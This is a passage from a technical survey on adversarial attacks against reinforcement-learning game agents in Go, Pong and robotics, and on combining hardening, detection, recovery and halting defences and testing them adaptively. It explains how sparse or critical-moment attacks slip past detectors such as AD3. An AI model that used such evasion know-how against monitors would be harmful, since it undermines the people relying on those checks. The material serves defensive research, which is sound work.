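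Under rules that exclude draws, every Go position is a win for one side or the other with perfect play, so v(s) is either one or zero. In the example, it drops to zero on the third ignored move. The adversary is far from perfect, so the victim might still win if the adversary blundered. That is unlikely, because filling the remaining liberties is easy and the adversary has already trained to do it.

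The program's estimate of its chances of winning is a poor warning of this attack because it falls only after the last move that could have helped. The operator needs another source of warning, such as a human observer or a check on the safety of large groups.

Whether a position is recoverable also depends on who takes over. Tseng and colleagues note that the shape inside the ring makes little difference to correct play and that a human can easily handle all the variations. A player of modest strength could therefore save a ring that a defended version of KataGo would lose. But that player would also have to protect the rest of the board, unless the program resumed play once the ring was safe.

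More search is less dependable. Two defended versions of KataGo still lost about half their games to the strongest cyclic adversaries, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits of search on every move, so a program that increased its search only after an alarm would probably do no better. If the alarm came after the third ignored move in the example, the game would already be lost, and the extra search would only detect this sooner.

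These results describe whole games and don't show where search stops helping. To find out, researchers could take a lost game, go back from the capture one move at a time, and let the program continue from each position with more visits. The latest position from which it usually won would be the last recoverable one for that amount of search. The same replay could test a slower, deeper search as an alarm by recording when its estimate first fell below that of the program playing the game. The operator would have a useful warning if the drop came before the critical move, but a later drop would mean that the deeper search had the same blind spot.

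### Attacks at a few critical moments

An attacker needn't interfere throughout a game to win it. A 2017 attack by Lin and others, summarised by Lee and colleagues, altered the agent's observation only when the agent strongly preferred its best action to its worst. In Pong, that would tend to be when the ball is about to arrive, since the choice matters little while the ball is travelling away. Lin and others concluded that attacking at these moments was enough.

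Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to opponents who use only legal moves. They call a state critical if replacing the victim's action there with a random one would greatly reduce the victim's overall performance. Their adversary receives extra reward during training for misleading the victim in critical states, and they report that it succeeds more often than earlier adversarial policies. It can't see the victim's network, but it observes everything the victim observes, which most opponents in a real contest couldn't do.

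The adversary also earns reward for changing the victim's view only slightly while changing the victim's next action a great deal. This should make the attack harder for a detector that looks for unusual states to catch. A detector that monitors actions might still notice it if the changed actions are frequent enough to stand out.

Neither definition of a critical moment measures how much the moment affects who wins. Between equal Pong players, winning the first point instead of losing it raises the chance of winning the game by about 12.5 percentage points. At 20–20, the next point decides the game, so it matters about eight times as much. An attacker who knew the score could save its interference for the end of a close game.

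This saving isn't available against an agent that would otherwise win every rally, because the attacker must interfere in at least 21 rallies to reach 21 points first. Each rally may need very little interference, though. If corrupting three decisions as the ball arrives is enough to cause a miss, 21 misses take 63 attacked steps. If the agent wins 20 rallies in between and every rally lasts 43 steps, the game has about 1,760 steps, and the attacker has altered fewer than 4% of them.

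The score in such a game looks ordinary, and at 15–16 or 19–19 the agent would almost certainly win if a defence restored its normal play. But the detector may not have raised an alarm by then. In the earlier calculation for the two-action agent, even a near-ideal detector needed about 1,930 steps to notice an attack on 10% of steps, and this game would end before that. A detector that took the ball's position into account could do much better, because the agent would be missing balls that it normally returns.

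An attacker can defeat a recovery method in two ways. A constant attack builds a lead quickly but is easy to detect, while a sparse attack goes undetected for most of the game but leaves the score close. A defender has to measure both, since a detector tuned to catch constant attacks early may never respond to sparse ones. In games decided by a single fall, the attacker doesn't have to choose, because a few corrupted steps can go undetected and still end the game.

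### Whether to recover or halt

Lee and colleagues call it a crude defence for an agent to shut itself down when it detects an adversary, and they prefer a defence that lets the agent cope and keep playing. The race formula suggests that shutting down can be better if the rules void a halted game, because it then works as well at 0–20 as at 0–1.

If the rules award a draw instead, the operator can compare the half point a draw earns with the chance of winning from the current score. An agent that wins 75% of its points after recovery should play on at 0–13, where its chance of winning is 60%, and halt at 0–14, where it drops to 47%. An agent that wins 90% of its points should play on as late as 0–18 and halt at 0–19, and one that wins 99% should never halt. If stopping means a forfeit, playing on is better at every score.

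This comparison requires the operator to estimate p at the time of the alarm, when it is hardest to know, because p depends on the attack and the operator may not have identified it. Playing a few more rallies would give a better estimate, but each lost rally gives the opponent a point. If an agent with p at 0.75 is behind 0–13 and loses two rallies while the operator watches, its chance of winning falls from 60% to 34%.

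Improving the agent's moves and suspending the game can only work before the computer scores its 21st point, which ends the game. An alarm after that can only help support an appeal.

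## Combining defences and testing them against an informed attacker

A defender who has all four measures still has to decide when to use each one. A sensible order is:

1. Establish what the attacker can change (the agent's observations, the opponent's moves or the network itself) and what the rules award for a halted game.
2. Harden the agent against that kind of attack, and check that it still plays well when nobody attacks.
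3. Run a detector from the first step of the game.
4. Use recovery while the position is recoverable.
5. Halt just before it stops being recoverable, if the rules make a halted game worth more than playing on.

The first step can rule out some of the later ones. Cleaning the agent's input image doesn't help against an opponent who attacks through legal moves, and halting the agent doesn't help if that counts as a forfeit.

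### One game of Pong

The following example applies this order to one game. It assumes that:

- A third party adds a universal perturbation with ε = 0.02 to every frame, but can't change the game itself.
- The agent trained at a bound of 1/255, about a fifth of the attack's size, and loses every rally until recovery begins.
- The opponent scores every 43 steps.
- The AD3 detector raises its alarm at step 580.
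- Recovery starts at the alarm and lets the agent win 75% of the remaining points.
- After the alarm, the operator can halt the game at any time before it ends, and each side then gets half a point.

The score at the alarm is 0–13. According to the race formula, the agent has a 60% chance of winning from there, so playing to the end is worth 0.60 points on average, compared with 0.50 for halting.

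But the operator can combine these two. While the opponent has fewer than 20 points, the agent can lose the next rally and the operator can still halt for half a point, so playing on does no harm, however well or badly the recovery works. Once the opponent has 20 points, the agent must win every remaining rally. Its chance of doing so is 75% if it needs one point, 56% if it needs two and 42% if it needs three, so the operator should halt unless the agent has 19 or 20.

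| Operator's plan at 0–13 | Wins | Halted games | Losses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt immediately | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Play to the end | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Always halt at the opponent's 20th point | 47% | 53% | 0% | 0.74 |
| Halt at the opponent's 20th point unless the agent has 19 or 20 | 53% | 44% | 3% | 0.75 |

Waiting also gives the operator time to see how well the recovery works. If the recovery fails completely, the agent halts at 0–20 and still gets its half point.

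Officials might well refuse to let a side wait until it is about to lose and then claim a draw. If the operator has to claim promptly after the alarm, the choice is between the first two rows, and the agent should play on. This plan also depends on Pong's scoring, which makes it obvious when one more mistake will lose the game. A wrestling robot can lose in one fall, and a Go program may not recognise its last chance to save a group.

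Starting recovery sooner would help much more than timing the halt well. If the agent won 75% of points from the first rally, it would win over 99.9% of games. Lin and colleagues' Visual Foresight makes its own comparison on every frame, so it doesn't need to wait for AD3's alarm. In Pong, it left the agent's return in clean games at 21.0. A recovery method that does so little harm in clean games should run throughout, with AD3's alarm used only to decide whether to halt. The operator can save more disruptive responses, such as switching to another policy, until after an alarm.

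### Tests of combined defences

Tekgul and Marchal recommend combining recovery or hardening with suspension. They report a separate losing rate for each defence, but these rates can't be used to predict how a combination would perform, because recovery changes the actions that AD3 monitors. If Visual Foresight restores normal play, AD3 should raise no alarm and the agent can win. If it restores normal play only partly, the actions may look normal enough to delay the alarm while the agent still loses.

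This could matter under the UAP-O attack at ε = 0.02, where the agent lost three of ten games with Visual Foresight alone. AD3 detected the attack in every game without Visual Foresight, but with both defences running it might miss the attack in those three games. AD3 would also have to learn the agent's usual behaviour with Visual Foresight switched on, since a wrong prediction can change the agent's actions even in a clean game.

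Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, tested one combination on simulated robots. They left the robot's policy unchanged and added two networks. The first learns from clean play to compress and rebuild sequences of observations. If any value in the rebuilt observation differs from the received one by more than a set threshold, the defence raises an alarm. The second network then estimates the true observation, and the policy acts on that estimate. Without an alarm, the policy acts on the received observation, so only false alarms can affect clean play.

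The second network learns from examples of attacks. Xiong and colleagues produced these by recording clean play and altering the recordings afterwards, so no robot had to fall over during training. They could also add a penalty, like the one used to train SA-DQN, that discourages the robot from changing its action under attack. They calculated the attacks for this penalty through the second network and the policy together, which prepares the defence for an attacker who knows about both.

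Xiong and colleagues report that the combination performed about as well under attack as the best adversarial training and didn't reduce performance without an attack. However, their robots have no opponent, so the experiments can't show whether an alarm would come before a lead became decisive. Nobody seems to have published a test of hardening, detection, recovery and halting together in a competitive game.

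### Choosing a defence before the attacker responds

A test against known attacks can overstate protection and also lead the defender to choose the wrong defence. Suppose a defender has two options, with the following invented chances of avoiding a loss:

| Defence | Constant attack | Sparse attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening alone | 90% | 40% |
| Detection and recovery | 70% | 60% |

If the defender tests only the constant attack, hardening looks better than detection and recovery. An attacker who knows this can switch to the sparse attack and reduce the agent's chance of winning to 40%. Detection and recovery would have kept it at 60% or more against either attack.

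This is a small Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the defender's general problem in this form:

choose π to maximise [min over ν in BR(π) of V(π, ν)]

Here π is the defender's policy, ν is the attacker's, and V is the defender's expected return. BR(π) is the set of the attacker's best responses to π. The minimum matters when several responses are equally good for the attacker but give the defender different returns. McMahan and colleagues argue that preparing for one particular attack isn't enough. An attacker could lie about its method to make the defender choose a policy that suits the attacker.

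The attacker has an easier problem than the defender. Finding the best attack on a fixed policy means solving an ordinary Markov decision process, whether the attacker can change only the observations or also the state, the action and the reward. The time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the policy. An attacker who knows neither the game nor the policy can learn a best attack through repeated play.

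The defender's problem is much harder when the attacker can alter observations. The current observation may be false, so the best action generally depends on everything the agent has seen. Even against a fixed attack, the agent has to act without knowing the true state, which is already a hard problem. McMahan and colleagues show that finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known that works in every case. The problem remains hard when both sides are restricted to policies without memory.

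If the agent always sees the true state and the game has a fixed maximum length, the defender can find the best policy efficiently by working backwards from the last step. For each action, the defender calculates how the attacker would respond, then chooses the action with the best result. This method covers attacks that replace the agent's chosen action with another. However, the computation grows with the number of states, and Go and games played from images have far too many, so defenders of such games have to rely on training and testing.

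McMahan and colleagues illustrate the theory with an agent that crosses a 10-by-10 grid in a game of 20 steps. The agent earns 1 point for each step that ends in the far corner and loses 20 each time it enters lava. The shortest path takes 18 moves, so the best possible score is 3. The attacker can interfere only in two unmonitored areas of the grid. The agent's original path crosses one of them, and its score falls to −100 under the best attack on its observations and to −160 when the attacker changes the agent's actions.

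With the best defence, the agent takes a path between the two areas. It never goes where the attacker could create a false observation, so it has none to correct. It still scores 3 because the safe path is just as short. A detour of two moves would have lowered the score to 1, and in some games the agent can't avoid the attacker at all.

Peng and colleagues say that PATROL, which trains agents towards an equilibrium in two-player games, also uses a Stackelberg model and assumes the defender has prior knowledge of the attacker's agent. The PATROL paper, however, describes a defender who doesn't know the attack in advance. Both descriptions could be right if the defender knows which player may be hostile but not how that player will behave.

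### How a detector restricts the attacker

McMahan and colleagues warn that even the best policy may be of little use against an attacker with too much power, and they recommend better detection to limit what the attacker can do. A detector can do this without ever raising an alarm, because an attacker who wants to avoid detection has to give up the attacks the detector would catch.

Tekgul and Marchal say that an attacker who alters fewer steps to avoid AD3 also weakens the attack, but they don't measure by how much. AD3 still protects the agent without raising an alarm if the weaker attack wins hardly any games, but if the attack still wins most of them, AD3 has mainly made it harder to detect. They also expect AD3 to miss targeted attacks, which alter only a limited number of observations to lead the agent into a particular state, and they leave defences against these to later work.

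*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a theory of detection to attackers who start late or switch the attack on and off. It describes switching by the attack fraction, the long-run share of time that the attack is on. The results hold with high probability as the agent's experience of every state and action grows without limit, so they can't guarantee an alarm within a game of Pong, which may last only a minute or two.

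### Adaptive testing

Since finding an exact solution is infeasible, a defender can approximate the attacker's response by trying to break the finished defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the defence is fully specified. The attacker may use everything about the defence, limited only by the access the test allows. If the defender then changes anything, the attacker must get another turn. The paper compares this last attack to the final test of an ordinary model on new data.

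By this definition, the perfect results for AD3 in Pong don't come from an adaptive test, because the five attacks were designed to mislead the agent, not to avoid the detector. *PolicyGuard* comes closer, since the attacker used the detector's model to look for less conspicuous actions. But the defender then updated the model before scoring the backdoored agent. A full test would let the attacker respond to the updated model.

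The word "adaptive" has another meaning in computer security. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on attacks on language-model agents, distinguishes a "defense-adaptive" attacker, who knows how the defence works, from an "iterative-adaptive" one, who improves an attack by repeatedly trying it on the target. Researchers should state which kind of attacker they tested against. In a tournament, an opponent may know the defence in detail but have few chances to practise against it.

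*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on thirteen published image defences. For each defence, the researchers read the original paper to find reasons why it might still fail, then developed an attack around those weaknesses. They conclude that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test, not that the underlying techniques are worthless. For reinforcement learning, *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) calls training against known adversaries a sufficient defence against known attacks, but notes that new adversaries remain effective. This happened in the Go experiments, where freshly trained adversaries beat each defended program.

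A single new attack may also fail only because its settings were poor. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* tested each agent against hundreds of adversaries and based its score on the strongest one. One of the attack methods alone had 30 different settings. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the adversary that does best in a small number of games may partly have been lucky, so the tester should play new games against it and report those results.

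Testers also have to decide how to combine results from different attacks. Suppose the agent starts from ten positions, and one attack wins from three while a second wins from three others. Reporting only the best single result gives a losing rate of 30%, but an attacker who knew which attack to use in each position would win 60%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends the second, per-position method of counting for images. In a game, 60% is an upper limit for these two attacks, because a real attacker has to choose between them before knowing the result.

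### How much access to give the test attacker

A defender can find weaknesses with less effort than an outsider by giving a test attacker access to the agent's network. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, using a two-player football game in which each agent controls a team of eleven. They trained 20 target agents for 50 million steps each, then trained adversaries that could see the game as well as the target's action probabilities, its estimate of who was doing better, its network's internal activity, or all three.

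Adversaries that could see the target agent's internal activity did as well after 5 million training steps as ordinary adversaries did after 50 million, and they continued to improve. Casper and colleagues point out that developers always have this access to their own agents, while attackers often don't. A defender who tests only with ordinary adversaries needs ten times as many training steps to do as well, and may stop before finding a weakness that an attacker who trains for longer would find.

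A defence that survives these stronger adversaries deserves more confidence than one that survives ordinary ones. A failure is harder to interpret, because an opponent without the same access might need far more practice to find the same weakness. The defender should therefore report how much access and computation the attacker needed.

### What a test should report

The table compares the main measures a report should include with those available for AD3 in Pong.

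| Measure | Tekgul and Marchal's results for AD3 in Pong |
|---|---|
| Wins, losses and halted games, each counted separately | Losing rate only, with halted games not counted as losses |
| Score when the alarm sounds | Not reported |
| False alarms in clean games | None, with a precision of 1.0 |
| Performance without an attack | Losing rate of 0.0 |
| Attacker's access and computing | Full access to the network, and 5 to 138 seconds to prepare a universal perturbation against the DQN agent |
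| Results against attackers trained after the defence is final | Not reported |

The first two measures would show how much the alarm helped. *PolicyGuard*'s main results come from 10,000 individual steps, sampled evenly from clean and backdoored agents, so they show how well its detector separates the two kinds of step but not how many losses its alarms could prevent.

A report also needs enough games to support its claims. To show with 95% confidence that its losing rate is below 1%, an agent must play 299 games without a loss, because an agent that lost 1% of its games would do this less than 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495). Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 games without a loss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. If the agent loses once, it needs 473 games in total to show that its rate is below 1%.

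By the same calculation, a defender who wants to show that fewer than 1% of clean games raise a false alarm needs 299 clean games without one. In Pong, 299 short games of about a minute each would take five hours at normal speed, although a simulator can run much faster. The same number of Go games, with thousands of visits per move, would take far more computing time.

These figures assume that the games are independent. If the agent, the attack and the game behave identically each time, 299 games may contain no more information than one. The tester should vary the starting conditions and random seeds, and train the agent and the attacker more than once each. The 1% limit applies only to the attacker in the test, so a new attacker could still win every game.

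### Testing tools

Researchers have often written their own software for each experiment, which makes results hard to compare. *RoAd-RL* separates the policy, attack, defence and measurements into modules, so a tester can replace one without rewriting the others. It calculates results for several perturbation bounds and random seeds. This makes it easier to see where a defence starts to fail. For example, the hardened Pong agent's performance drops suddenly between ε = 0.01 and 0.02.

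*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general tool that works with common game simulators. It adds code that runs before and after each step and whenever the game resets. A tester can use this code to alter what the agent sees, change the state of the game or check for a failure, while the tool records every step. In Pong, the tester could save the score at each alarm or, if the simulator allows it, start games at 0–13 to measure how often the defended agent recovers.

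One demonstration uses Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and try to get four in a row. Gross and colleagues tested a trained second player against each possible first move. It always won after four of them and lost after the other three. If the first player chose columns at random, the second player would win 57% of games, but an opponent who knew the results could beat it every time with a legal move.

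The choice of search method also affects which weaknesses a test finds. In a spacecraft-landing game, Gross and colleagues varied the initial force on the craft and searched for failures in three ways. Two directed searches found particular clusters of failures, while random testing showed that the agent was especially unsafe when pushed down and to the right.

Gross and colleagues also looked for cases where an agent solved a problem but failed an easier version of it. They found over 100 such cases in a task where an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. A similar check could be used for recovery in Pong. If a defended agent usually wins from 0–13, it should also win from 0–10 under the same attack. A failure would suggest that the estimate of its recoverable positions is wrong.

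The tester still has to design an attack for the particular defence, because the tool doesn't provide a way to select one. Gross and colleagues regard random noise as a special kind of adversarial attack, but in the Pong test bed noise did no significant harm at a bound where deliberate attacks made the agent lose every game. An agent that has passed only a noise test may therefore have almost no protection against an informed attacker. The tool also can't yet run tests in parallel, so playing hundreds of games against each new attacker would be slow.
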